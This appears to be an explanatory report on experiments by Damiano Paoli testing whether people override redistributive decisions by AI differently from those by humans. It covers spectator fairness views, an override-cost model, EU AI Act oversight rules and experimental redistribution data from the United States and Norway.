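# Do people override redistributive decisions differently when an AI made them?

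## Background: redistribution, fairness views and human oversight

Two people do the same short task online. When they finish, one has 6 dollars and the other has nothing. A third person, whose own pay does not depend on the outcome, learns how the gap arose and may move money from one worker to the other. A fourth person then sees the resulting division and can either let it stand or pay a small fee to change it. If an AI system replaces the third person and nothing else changes, the fourth person may step in more often, less often or equally often, and it is not obvious which, or why.

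The third party in this story makes a redistributive decision, meaning a choice about how to divide earnings between other people, from which the chooser gains nothing. Experimental economists call such a chooser a spectator. The fourth person is an overseer, meaning anyone who may change another's decision, and her change is an override. The story follows an experiment designed by Damiano Paoli of the University of Bologna, who calls the overseer a reviewer. *Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions* (Paoli, 2025) is the plan for the experiment, filed in a public registry a few weeks before the planned start. It lists the divisions that reviewers would see as pairs of numbers, (6,0), (5,1), (4,2) and (3,3), without naming a currency.

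### What a chooser with nothing to gain reveals

If one of the two workers divided the money, her motive would be unclear. She might keep all 6 dollars because she believed she had earned them, or only because she wanted them. A spectator gets the same pay whatever she decides, so self-interest doesn't affect her choice. The workers actually take home what she decides, which makes her answer harder to dismiss than an opinion on a questionnaire. Her choice mostly reflects her idea of a fair division, although she can still click carelessly or pick the division she thinks the experimenter hopes to see.

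The experimenter also has to control the source of inequality (the reason one worker earned more) and tell the spectator what it was. In Paoli's design, the extra money goes either to the worker who performed better (Merit) or to one chosen by a random draw (Luck). Merit and Luck are equally likely. The workers know that a third party will see their earnings and may redistribute them.

How a spectator responds to the source of an inequality shows her fairness view, or her rule for a fair division. An egalitarian always wants an equal division, so she changes 6–0 to 3–3 even if the worker with 6 dollars solved twice as many problems. A meritocrat accepts inequality only if performance produced it, so she leaves the 6 dollars with the better worker but splits them 3–3 if a random draw awarded them. A libertarian leaves earnings unchanged, whether they came from performance or a random draw.

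We can't tell from one decision whether a spectator is an egalitarian, a meritocrat or a libertarian. A spectator who splits a lucky 6–0 evenly could be an egalitarian or a meritocrat, and one who leaves an earned 6–0 alone could be a meritocrat or a libertarian. Paoli's plan has every spectator decide for one Merit pair and one Luck pair, which separates the three views. Real answers will fit these types less neatly. Someone who turns an earned 6–0 into 4–2 may be a meritocrat who thinks the better worker deserved more, but not that much more, or an egalitarian who hesitated to go all the way to 3–3.

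The reviewer knows less than the spectator. She sees the final division and whether a human or an AI made it, but she must pay the fee to learn whether the original gap came from Merit or Luck. This hardly matters to an egalitarian, who considers 6–0 wrong either way, but without knowing this a meritocrat cannot tell whether 6–0 is exactly right or badly wrong.

### Advice, choice, rating and override

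Studies of how people respond to machine decisions cover several different acts, and readers easily mistake a result about one for a result about another.

In *taking advice*, a person making her own judgement sees a machine's recommendation and may move toward it, as when a judge reads a computed risk score before ruling on bail. In *choosing a decision-maker*, a person settles whether a human or a machine will decide before she sees any outcome, so she has to rely on what she expects of each across all the cases that might come up. *Rating a decision* means saying afterwards how fair or trustworthy it was, which costs nothing and changes nobody's pay. *Overriding* means paying a cost to change a decision that has already been made and would otherwise take effect.

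Someone who would always choose a human decision-maker may still let an AI's 3–3 split stand because she would have chosen the same split. Someone who trusts machines to be impartial may pay to undo a particular machine's 6–0 split. A reviewer may rate a 4–2 split as unfair but leave it alone because correcting it isn't worth the fee to her. Inattention also has opposite effects when people take advice and when they oversee decisions. A person who ignores a machine's advice keeps her own answer, which a researcher will record as relying on the machine too little, while an overseer who ignores a machine's decision accepts it.

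The published evidence already contains a mismatch of this sort. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022), which reviews much of that evidence, cites studies in which people rate decisions by algorithms as less fair and less trustworthy than decisions by humans. It also cites a long line of work in which people, including experts, defer to automated systems and check less carefully when one is present. Both findings can be true, so people's general opinion of machine decisions is a poor guide to how they respond to a particular one.

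The downside of overriding a decision also varies with the setting. An override costs a small fee in Paoli's design, but in an office it may carry a career risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor points out in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that operators may leave a system's output alone because they fear the consequences of overriding it if it later proves correct, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it. Operators who leave an output alone therefore may not agree with it.

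### Who decided, or how unfair the result may be

If reviewers override AI decisions more often than human ones, one possible explanation is that people treat a decision differently because a machine made it. Psychologists have named two such tendencies, which have opposite effects. Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm's judgement even when it is at least as good as a human's. Automation bias is people's tendency to defer to an automated system and scrutinise its output less than they otherwise would. Green describes two forms of automation bias: people fail to act because the system raised no alert, or they follow the system even when other evidence plainly contradicts it.

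The other explanation is that people hold different beliefs about how humans and AIs decide, whatever their attitude to machines. Take a meritocratic reviewer who sees a 6–0 split. If the gap came from Merit, she considers it fair. If it came from Luck, 3 dollars went to the wrong person. Suppose she believes that human spectators seldom leave a lucky gap untouched, so a 6–0 split from a human has only a one in ten chance of resting on luck. She has no idea how the AI decides, so she puts its chance at one in two. She therefore expects an average of 30 cents to be misallocated if the human's decision stands and 1.50 dollars if the AI's does. This average is the expected fairness cost, the unfairness an overseer expects to remain if the decision stands, averaged over what she does not know. She will override the AI more readily, as the formal model of the decision shows precisely, though she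 may have no objection to AI. If she instead believed that the AI rewards performance more consistently than people do, she would override it less.

Paoli's registration draws roughly this distinction between two mechanisms. The black-box effect is a difference in overrides that arises because uncertainty about how the AI decides changes what the reviewer expects. Intrinsic AI aversion is a reluctance to let an AI's decision stand even when the reviewer believes it is as good as a human's. A raw comparison of override rates would mix the two. Separating them requires knowing what reviewers believed, so the plan includes paying them for accurate estimates of how likely each division was to come from Merit.

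The remedy also depends on why overseers override an AI. Showing them its record should change what they do if they override it because they cannot tell how it treats luck and performance, but should make little difference if they simply do not want a machine deciding.

### What European law expects of overseers

The question matters in practice because Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires providers to build high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the consolidated wording in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseer must be able to understand the system's limits and interpret its output. The overseer must also be able to decide not to use the system, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. This last requirement combines several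 of the acts described above. Declining to use a system is a choice of decision-maker, disregarding its output can be a response to advice, and reversing it is an override.

The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name. It does not warn about the opposite error, in which an overseer rejects a sound decision because a machine made it. Even the existing warning may be only partly effective, because automation bias comes partly from design and working conditions. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for putting the duty mainly on providers, which leaves those causes poorly covered.

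The high-risk uses listed in *Annex III* include some that involve redistribution. Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include a system that recommends to a case handler whether someone should get unemployment benefit, how much and for how long, and another that ranks people for a limited supply of home-care hours. The home-care example is closest to the two workers and their 6 dollars, because giving one person an hour leaves one less for the others. Most benefit decisions are less similar, because a case handler applies entitlement rules that somebody else wrote and has much less room than a spectator in an experiment to act on her own view of fairness.

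These duties do not apply yet. Under the original timetable, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Article 113*, they would have started on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, which include public assistance, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, however, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a benefits agency with an older system that has not significantly changed could have almost four more years.

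Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, find three arguments in the literature for expecting human oversight to make decisions fairer. People may catch an AI's biases and errors, they can answer for a decision where a machine cannot, and they can take account of circumstances that a fixed standard misses. Corrêa et al. conclude that the AI Act only partly delivers on these hopes, and note that its binding articles never define fairness. An overseer under Article 14 can therefore reverse a decision without any guidance from the Act on whether a fair division is an equal one or one based on what people earned.

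### Green's objection

Green objects to a more basic assumption behind human oversight, that people can correct an algorithm's mistakes. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that all of them rely on this assumption. Twenty restrict decisions that rest "solely" on automation, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. The evidence did not support the assumption. People were bad at telling good algorithmic outputs from bad ones, so they typically made decisions worse when they departed from the algorithm. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. When judges in several American jurisdictions departed from the algorithm, it was often to detain defendants it had recommended for release. Green reports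 an exception, a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

His second objection follows from this. An oversight rule that does not work does harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame onto the clerk who failed to catch the error. He would require agencies to justify publicly why they need an algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before they use the algorithm.

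Green's argument against assuming that human involvement is a safeguard is strong, but it is less clear how far it applies to redistribution. Much of Green's evidence comes from officials who receive a prediction and then decide for themselves, which is closer to taking advice than to overriding a decision already made. Predictions can also be checked against outcomes, such as whether a defendant appears in court, so a researcher can count the overrides that made things worse. No such outcome shows whether a division of 6 dollars was right. Nowak (2026) faced the same difficulty in *AllotNet*, a preprint about a model for allocating humanitarian aid. Real judgements about who should get what have no known correct answers to test against, so Nowak had to test the model on an invented population whose preferences were known in advance.

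Nobody can judge whether a reviewer's override is correct without first choosing a fairness view. It is easier to check whether she is consistent, by seeing if she treats the same division differently when its label changes from human to AI. In Paoli's plan, the reviewers are the same people who acted as spectators a week earlier, so a researcher can also compare how a reviewer handles other people's divisions with the divisions she made herself.

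## Theory: when changing a decision is worth its cost

A reviewer weighs a fee from her own earnings against an unfairness that affects two strangers and that she may only be guessing at. Economists write this trade-off as a rule that compares a benefit with a cost. Writing out the rule makes it easier to see which parts can change when an AI replaces the human decision-maker.

Paoli has publicly described his model only in outline. *Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions* mentions a "stylized theoretical framework". On *Working Papers*, a page of abstracts, Paoli adds that people in the model differ from one another and lack some information, and he calls what a reviewer risks by doing nothing the "expected fairness cost of non-intervention". Neither source gives equations, so the rule below is a reconstruction from these descriptions and from published models of fairness.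 It probably resembles the original, since Paoli spent the spring of 2025 at the Norwegian School of Economics as a guest of Bertil Tungodden, who co-wrote most of those models. But the original may measure unfairness differently or include additional terms.

### From a division to a belief about its source

Let *a* be the division that the reviewer sees and *t* the type of decision-maker, human or AI. She can infer something about the hidden source of the gap from the division, as long as she thinks that spectators treat earned gaps differently from those due to luck.

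Suppose she expects human spectators to leave a 6–0 gap alone in 80 out of every 100 Merit pairs and 20 out of every 100 Luck pairs, and to split the money evenly in the rest. Merit and Luck are equally common, so out of 200 pairs 100 end at 6–0, and 80 of those are Merit pairs. When she sees 6–0 from a human, she should therefore put the chance of Merit at 0.8. In general, her belief in Merit is

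p = P(a | Merit, t) / [P(a | Merit, t) + P(a | Luck, t)]

where P(a | Merit, t) is the share of Merit pairs in which she expects a decision-maker of type *t* to choose division *a*. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, in the simple form it takes when the two sources start out equally likely.

She can form a p even if she doesn't know how the AI decides. Suppose she thinks the AI is equally likely to be perfectly meritocratic or to never move any money. A meritocratic AI would leave 6–0 alone only in Merit pairs, and a passive one would leave it alone in every pair. On average, she expects to see 6–0 in all Merit pairs and half of the Luck pairs, so p is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

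Real people may not calculate this well. *Fairness and limited information* (Cappelen, de Haan and Tungodden, 2022) studies spectators who saw two workers' earnings but not how much was due to performance or luck. It estimates that most of these spectators were meritocrats who did not update their beliefs as Bayes' rule requires. Some ignored what the earnings revealed and kept their initial beliefs. In many settings, a meritocrat who does this divides the money equally, as an egalitarian would. Others ignored how large a role luck played in general and attributed the earnings entirely to performance, which leads a meritocrat to leave the earnings unchanged, as a libertarian would.

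Ignoring the clue is a more serious mistake for a reviewer than forgetting the general odds. If she ignores the clue, her p stays at 0.5 whatever division she sees, and labelling the decision "AI" cannot change it. Forgetting the general odds does no harm when Merit and Luck are equally likely, because even odds don't favour either answer. People differ widely in how they make these mistakes, so a researcher can't calculate p from what spectators did and assume that reviewers believe it. In Paoli's plan, each reviewer instead states her own p eight times, once for each of the four divisions under each label.

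### From a belief to an expected fairness cost

The simplest measure of unfairness is the number of dollars held by the wrong worker. The first number in each division is the money of the worker who originally earned more, and the original division here is 6–0. An egalitarian thinks this worker should have 3 dollars, and a libertarian thinks he should have 6. A meritocrat thinks he should have 6 if the source was Merit and 3 if it was Luck, so she has to average over the two.

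At 5–1, the meritocrat thinks the high earner is 1 dollar short if the source was Merit and has 2 dollars too many if it was Luck. She assigns probability p to Merit and 1 − p to Luck, so her expected cost is p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p. The same steps give the other entries in the table.

| Reviewer's fairness view | 6–0 | 5–1 | 4–2 | 3–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Libertarian | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
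| Meritocrat | 3(1 − p) | 2 − p | 1 + p | 3p |
| Meritocrat, p = 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Meritocrat, p = 0.5, dollars squared | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

In the fourth row, a meritocrat who doesn't know where the gap came from expects the same 1.50 dollars of unfairness from every division, so she should be equally willing to pay to change any of them. Moving a dollar from the high earner to the low earner makes the outcome a dollar fairer if the source was Luck and a dollar less fair if it was Merit, and at even odds these effects cancel out.

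In the last row, she squares the error before averaging, so a 3-dollar error counts nine times as much as a 1-dollar error instead of three times. The extreme divisions, 6–0 and 3–3, are then almost twice as bad for her as the compromises, because each has an even chance of being completely wrong. A researcher who assumed that errors count in proportion to their size would expect meritocrats with p = 0.5 to override all four divisions equally often, and might mistake their tolerance of 4–2 for a preference for compromise.

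*A Meritocratic Origin of Egalitarian Behaviour* (Cappelen, Mollerstrom and colleagues, 2021) provides evidence on which assumption is closer to the truth. In its experiment, 222 students at George Mason University divided 20 dollars between two workers, one of whom had received all of it. The students knew only the probability that performance had decided who got the money, which took seven values from 0 to 100%. The researchers assumed that each student minimised the expected value of her error raised to some power, α, and estimated α separately for each meritocrat. At α = 1 the error is counted in plain dollars, and at α = 2 it is squared. The median α was 2.5, and 66% of the meritocrats were above 2, so the typical meritocrat in the experiment minded large errors even more than the last row of the table implies. At α = 2.5 and p = 0.5, the expected value of her error raised to the power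 α would be about 2.3 times as large for 6–0 as for 5–1.

But individuals varied a great deal. Some meritocrats had an α close to 1, while others were so averse to large errors that they moved toward an equal split when they were even slightly unsure. Two people with the same fairness view and beliefs could therefore override quite different divisions.

Cappelen and colleagues also surveyed about 2,000 people in the United States and Norway. They asked how to split a 200-dollar bonus when there was a 75% chance that one man had done the better job, on the understanding that the better worker deserved all of it. Respondents gave him 67% on average, and only 15% gave him everything. With α at 2.5, the model predicts a share of just under 68%. The match may be partly luck, since the survey question was hypothetical and the value of α came from American students, but it suggests that the students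 were not unusual.

Redistribution was free in the experiment, so these estimates show where students would put the money but not how much they would pay to put it there.

The model of Cappelen and colleagues also defines merit differently from the table. Their meritocrat wants to reward the better performer, who may also be the winner of a random draw. If there was a 50% chance that performance decided the earnings, there is a 75% chance that the high earner was the better worker, because a random draw also picks the better worker half the time. The meritocrat in the table cares only about the source of the earnings, and thinks a 3–3 split is exactly right after a random draw.

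If loss is measured in squared dollars, the distinction doesn't change what a reviewer gains by paying. At p = 0.5, someone who wants to reward the better worker faces an expected loss of 9 if 6–0 stands and 4.5 if she pays and acts on what she learns, so she gains 4.5, as in the table. If loss is measured in plain dollars, the distinction matters a lot. After a random draw she doesn't know who worked harder, so every division is equally bad in expectation and she would never pay to undo 6–0.

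### The override rule

We can now state the rule. The reviewer pays if

w × C(a, t) + d > f

Here C is her expected fairness cost, f is the fee and w is the weight she puts on fairness. If C is measured in plain dollars, w is how much of her own money she would give up to correct one misallocated dollar. The last term, d, is the extra amount she would pay to replace a decision simply because an AI made it, so d is zero when a human made the decision.

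In Paoli's first study, a reviewer who pays the fee learns the source and can then choose a new division. The rule includes all of C because she can remove all the unfairness she was worried about.

Much of what a meritocrat gets for the fee can be information about the source. Suppose her loss is the squared difference between the actual division and the one she considers fair, and she puts the probability of Merit at 0.5. If she could change the division without learning the source, she would choose 4.50–1.50, the average of the two divisions she might consider fair, and her expected loss would still be 2.25. At 5–1 her expected loss is 2.5, of which 2.25 comes from not knowing the source and only 0.25 from the division being slightly off her best guess. She might therefore pay to change a division that already looks sensible to her. An egalitarian doesn't need the information and pays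 only to change the division.

Paoli's registration describes the fee in the first study only as small, so this example uses the 0.30-dollar fee from his second study. At that price, an egalitarian overrides a human's 6–0 split if she would give up more than 10 cents to correct a misallocated dollar, but overrides a 4–2 split only if she would give up more than 30 cents. People won't follow this rule exactly, because some will click carelessly or pay out of curiosity. The share who override should therefore rise gradually as w × C increases, with a few overrides even where C is zero.

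### How the label changes what a reviewer expects

The label can affect C only through p. In the table below, a reviewer has one belief about human spectators and one of three possible beliefs about the AI. Each decision-maker either leaves the 6–0 division alone or changes it to 3–3. The percentages are invented, and the costs are for a meritocrat, in plain dollars.

| The reviewer's belief | Leaves 6–0 alone, Merit | Leaves 6–0 alone, Luck | Cost of 6–0 | Cost of 3–3 |
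|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human spectators | 80% | 20% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Unpredictable AI | 60% | 40% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Consistent AI | 95% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Hands-off AI | 100% | 67% | 1.20 | 0 |

If the reviewer finds the AI unpredictable, a 6–0 split from it signals Merit with a p of only 0.6, compared with 0.8 for a human. Her expected cost doubles from 0.60 to 1.20 dollars. With a fee of 0.30 dollars, she overrides the human's 6–0 split only if w is above 0.5, but overrides the AI's if w is above 0.25. Because of this black-box effect, a reviewer with a w of 0.3 would let the human's decision stand but pay to undo an identical one by the AI, even though d is zero.

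Only reviewers with a w between 0.25 and 0.5 would change their behaviour in this way. Those above 0.5 override both decisions, and those below 0.25 override neither. The size of the black-box effect in an experiment therefore depends on how many participants fall within this range, and a different fee could make it larger or smaller even if people's beliefs stayed the same.

The other two rows involve a belief about how the AI behaves more than uncertainty about it, so the name "black box" fits them less well, but they work through the same p. The consistent AI lowers the cost of both divisions. A reviewer who thinks the AI leaves most lucky gaps in place and never evens out an earned one will be suspicious of its 6–0 splits and confident in its 3–3 splits.

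Some people may also dislike not knowing the odds, apart from any effect this has on p. Suppose someone puts the probability of Merit at 0.6 for both a human and an AI, but is sure of the figure for the human and guessing for the AI. The rule gives the same C for both. If she still overrides the AI more often, a researcher who compares decisions with equal p will count the difference as part of d. The difference arguably belongs with the black-box effect, because explaining how the AI decides would remove it.

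### Finding the aversion term

Neither an egalitarian's cost nor a libertarian's depends on p. If people with these views respond differently to the same division depending on its label, uncertainty about the source cannot explain the difference, and the evidence points to d.

Suppose an egalitarian has a w of 0.12 and a d of $0.10, and the fee is again 30 cents. At 6–0, her concern for fairness is worth 36 cents, so she overrides both the human and the AI. At 4–2, it is worth 12 cents, and the extra 10 cents for the AI still doesn't reach the fee, so she overrides neither. The label matters only at 5–1, where she would pay up to 24 cents to correct the human and 34 cents to correct the AI, so she overrides only the AI.

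This test would have too few egalitarians to detect a modest d if Paoli's 300 reviewers resembled the 222 students in the experiment by Cappelen and colleagues. Only 24 of those students always split the money equally, and a similar share of the reviewers would be about 32 people. The test could also produce a false positive by misclassifying a meritocrat as an egalitarian because she happened to split an earned gap evenly as a spectator. Her beliefs about the AI would then show up as aversion.

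A researcher can also use everyone's data, adjust for the beliefs that reviewers reported, and treat any remaining gap between human and AI at equal p as d. But if reported p is a noisy measure of what reviewers believe, adjusting for it removes only part of the black-box effect, and the estimate of d includes the rest.

In *Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (AEA RCT Registry, 2026), the plan for his second study, Paoli notes that the first design tests both mechanisms at once. Reviewers in the second study therefore learn the source before they decide. A meritocrat then knows whether a division is fair, and p drops out of the rule. The divisions are 4–0 and 2–2, and paying the fee switches one to the other. If she considers a division unfair, she pays when 2w + d exceeds 0.30 dollars. If she considers it fair, paying would make it unfair, so she pays only when d exceeds 0.30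 + 2w. A moderate aversion should therefore appear mainly where the AI got the division wrong. This is the cleanest test for d, but it cannot detect a black-box effect, because it removes the uncertainty that causes one.

The value of d can be negative, since Paoli allows for reviewers who would rather defer to an AI than to a person. A positive d can come from respect for people rather than dislike of AI. A reviewer may let a stranger's 4–0 split of lucky earnings stand because she respects his right to a different view of fairness, and may see no such view to respect in an AI. She would then override the AI more often. The override rule can't distinguish this motive from a dislike of AI, because both raise her willingness to override the AI relative to the human and leave C unchanged.

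Some models of people working with AI have no term like d. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, assume that AI advice affects a person's accuracy only through the probability it implies. They tested this assumption by asking people to classify statements as true or false under five arrangements for using an AI's predictions. Accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of their forecast in all five.

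Participants did give the AI's predictions too little weight, but Agarwal and colleagues traced almost all of this to people's overconfidence in their own judgement. Giving an AI too little weight can therefore look like algorithm aversion even when people don't dislike the AI. The result is weaker evidence that d is zero, because no participant saw the same prediction attributed to a human.

### How the effects can cancel

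Both mechanisms can be at work even when a reviewer overrides humans and AIs equally often, because they can cancel out. For example, a meritocrat with a w of 0.6 might consider the AI consistent. Correcting a 6–0 split is then worth 36 cents to her if a human made it, but only 9 cents if the AI did. If she also has a d of 27 cents, the total for the AI rises to 36 cents. Her dislike of AI exactly offsets her confidence in its fairness, so she pays the 30-cent fee both times.

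Opposing effects can also cancel out across a group. For example, uncertainty might make the 60% of reviewers who are meritocrats override the AI 10 percentage points more often, while making the other 40% defer to the AI and override it 15 points less often. The overall difference would then be zero.

The effect of beliefs can disappear from an average even when no other effect offsets it. For the hands-off AI in the table, the meritocrat's cost is 1.20 dollars at 6–0 and nothing at 3–3. For human spectators it is 0.60 at both. The average over the two divisions is therefore 0.60 for both the AI and the humans, though she should treat the AI's 6–0 and 3–3 very differently. An experiment that shows every reviewer each division equally often, as the strategy method does, and reports a single override rate could miss this completely. Researchers need to compare the AI and human labels separately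 for each division and fairness view, which leaves fewer observations for each comparison.

### Giving too much and giving too little

Under the rule so far, a misplaced dollar counts the same whichever worker goes without it. Cappelen, Cappelen and Tungodden (2023) give reason to doubt this in *Second-Best Fairness*. They distinguish false positives, where someone gets more than they deserve, from false negatives, where someone gets less. In large experiments in the United States and Norway, most people were more concerned about false negatives, though responses differed between the two countries and across political views.

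Folkestad (2023), in *FAIR paper published in American Economic Review*, describes the main experiment of a study with 26,500 participants, who decided whether to pay a worker who had claimed compensation meant only for workers without a job offer. Most participants were strongly averse either to paying an ineligible worker or to refusing an eligible one, so someone with the average attitude would be fairly unusual.

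*False positives and false negatives in distributive choices* (Cappelen, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2016), an early version of the research, illustrates how strongly a person can prefer one kind of error to another. Spectators divided 16 dollars among eight workers, some of whom had falsely claimed to have done a task. The spectators could pay 4 dollars each to four workers who had done the task, or 2 dollars each to all eight. With one cheater in the group, a spectator who pays only four workers leaves three honest workers with nothing (three false negatives) to avoid paying the cheater (one false positive). With three cheaters, a spectator who pays everyone accepts three false positives to avoid one false negative.

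The two workers share a fixed 6 dollars, so overpaying one underpays the other by the same amount, and each error is both a false positive and a false negative. If the reviewer applies the same two weights to both workers, the weights add up and affect only the size of w. The distinction between false positives and false negatives matters only if she cares which worker gets too little. She may think it worse to leave an unlucky worker with nothing than to take money from someone who earned it, or the reverse.

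Suppose a meritocrat gives twice as much weight to a dollar that the low earner wrongly lacks as to one that the high earner wrongly lacks. At p = 0.5, her costs for the four divisions, from 6–0 to 3–3, are 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5. With equal weights she was indifferent between the divisions, but now she prefers more equal ones and overrides somewhat like an egalitarian. If she doubles the weight on the high earner's losses instead, the costs are 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, and she resembles a libertarian.

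The weights also change how much the label matters to her. If she counts the low earner's losses twice, the unpredictable AI raises her cost at 6–0 from 1.20 to 2.40, an increase of 1.20 instead of 0.60. Her cost at 3–3 still rises by only 0.60. Two meritocrats who are equally unsure about the AI but weigh losses differently could therefore respond most strongly to opposite kinds of division. A researcher who ignored this might conclude that only one of them disliked AI.

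### The cost of going against a decision

The fee may not be the only thing that deters a reviewer from changing a decision. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, argue that people can treat an algorithm's recommendation as a default they are reluctant to depart from. A judge may hesitate to overrule a high-risk assessment, or a doctor may fear the consequences of departing from recommended procedure. In their model, a recommendation both informs the decision-maker and changes her preferences, so she follows it more than the information justifies. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, finds a pattern in bail decisions that fits this explanation.

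McLaughlin and Spiess discuss one remedy, algorithms that strategically withhold some recommendations, and show that it can improve the final decisions. This remedy has no close equivalent in oversight, because the reviewer needs to see the decision to review it. An organisation could hide the fact that an AI made the decision, but that would be hard to defend under a law like the AI Act, which expects overseers to understand the system.

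This reluctance, r, adds to the fee in the override rule, so the reviewer pays if w × C + d is more than f + r. If r is the same for human and AI decisions, people override both less often, but the comparison between the two is roughly unaffected. But r may well differ. A clerk might find it harder to justify overruling a system her agency paid for than overruling a colleague, or she might feel awkward about correcting a colleague but not a system.

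Comparing override rates cannot separate d from a difference in r. Someone who dislikes AI decisions by 10 cents, but finds them 10 cents harder to overrule, behaves exactly like someone with no feelings about AI. In an anonymous online experiment, r is probably small because nobody will ask the reviewer to explain herself. In a benefits office, r could be larger than d and work in the opposite direction, so even a precise estimate from the experiment might be a poor guide to what caseworkers would do.

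## How people and language models redistribute

If an AI divides money by a different rule than people do, an overseer has good reason to treat its 6–0 split differently from a person's. In large experiments, economists have measured how people divide money that was earned and money that was won by luck. Researchers have mostly tested language models on other tasks, so comparing them with people involves some guesswork.

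### Spectators in the United States and Norway

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2016) provide the most direct evidence on people in *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*. Their experiment starts from the same 6–0 gap as Paoli's. They hired 1,334 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paired them. They then recruited 1,000 adults in the United States and 1,000 in Norway as spectators, matching each country's population in age, gender and geography. Each spectator decided whether to redistribute the money between one real pair of workers. The workers never learned who had started with the money, so a spectator who moved it wasn't taking away money a worker expected to receive.

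Some spectators saw a worker who had received the 6 dollars by lottery, and others saw one who had received them for being more productive. A third group also saw a lottery winner, but for every dollar they moved to the poorer worker, the richer one lost 2 dollars. The table covers the spectators who could move money without this loss.

| | United States | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Split a lucky gap evenly | 53.5% | 78.4% |
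| Egalitarian (split an earned gap evenly) | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Libertarian (left a lucky gap untouched) | 29.4% | 13.8% |
| Meritocratic | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| None of these views | 17.8% | 8.1% |

Each spectator decided only once, so Almås and colleagues estimated the shares by comparing groups. The meritocratic share is the proportion who favoured the high earner when performance determined earnings, minus the proportion who did so when the lottery determined them. Researchers can use this method to estimate the share of meritocrats in a population, but not to identify individual meritocrats, as they can with Paoli's paired decisions.

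When performance instead of the lottery determined the workers' initial pay, the gap that spectators left between them grew by about 1.17 dollars on average in the United States and 0.93 dollars in Norway. Americans left larger gaps than Norwegians in every situation, with overall averages of 43% and 24% of the workers' combined pay. Conservatives left larger gaps than other people in both countries, but the political differences were smaller than the difference between the countries.

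Meritocrats were the largest group in both the United States and Norway, but not a majority in either, so whether an AI divides money "like people" depends on which people are meant. An AI that divided money equally even when the inequality was earned would match about one in seven Americans and more than one in three Norwegians.

Even the importance of merit may not be universal. In *Non-meritocrats or choice-reluctant meritocrats?*, Belguise, Huang and Mo (2024) start from evidence that the Chinese public does not appear to distinguish between inequality that is earned and inequality that comes from luck. As their title suggests, this could mean that people reject merit as a standard, or that they accept it but are reluctant to make the choice. The difference matters for oversight because someone reluctant to redistribute may also be reluctant to override a decision.

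### Gaps that are partly earned

Outside the laboratory, most income gaps come from a mixture of performance and luck. Cappelen, Moene and colleagues (2017), in *The merit primacy effect*, studied such mixtures with 1,005 American spectators from Mechanical Turk. In one version, a lottery determined who received $5.40 of the $6, and performance determined who received the other 60 cents. Another version reversed these amounts. The researchers kept only the pairs in which the same worker won both parts, so every spectator in the analysis saw a 6–0 gap and knew how much of it was earned.

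| Part of the 6 dollars due to performance | Average share left with the high earner | Split evenly | Left 6–0 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 68% | 10% |
| 10% | 68% | 22% | 16% |
| 90% | 79% | 18% | 27% |
| All | 72% | 28% | 23% |

The jump between the first two rows is the merit primacy effect, people's tendency to give merit more weight than its share of the earnings justifies. If spectators had weighted merit and luck in proportion, the high earner would have kept 57% when a tenth of the money was earned, but they let him keep 68%. He also kept more when a tenth of the money came from luck than when none did, which no consistent weighting of merit and luck can explain.

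An AI that weighted merit and luck in exact proportion would be more consistent than these spectators. Many of them would probably think it took too much from the high earner, so its consistency might lead them to override it. This can't happen in Paoli's experiments, where no gap comes from both merit and luck, but it could easily happen with bonuses or research grants.

### What a human's division reveals

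The first and last rows of the table also show how much a reviewer can learn from a person's decision. Out of 100 Merit pairs, 23 ended at 6–0, compared with 10 out of 100 Luck pairs. If Merit and Luck are equally common, a reviewer who knew the figures in these rows and saw a 6–0 split would put the chance of Merit at 23/33, or 0.70. After a 3–3 split, she would put it at 28/96, or 0.29.

These clues are weaker than those from the invented spectators in the theory section. In that example, a meritocratic reviewer expected 60 cents to be held by the wrong person after either division. With the measured rates, she should expect about 90 cents, so a consistently meritocratic AI would have a larger advantage over people than in the example.

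Compromises are harder for a strict meritocrat to interpret. About half of the spectators in the Merit group chose something other than 6–0 or an even split, compared with 22% in the Luck group, so the probability that a compromise came from the Merit group is about 0.69. She should therefore expect more unfairness from a human's 4–2 split (1.69 dollars) than from a 6–0 split, even though 4–2 looks more moderate.

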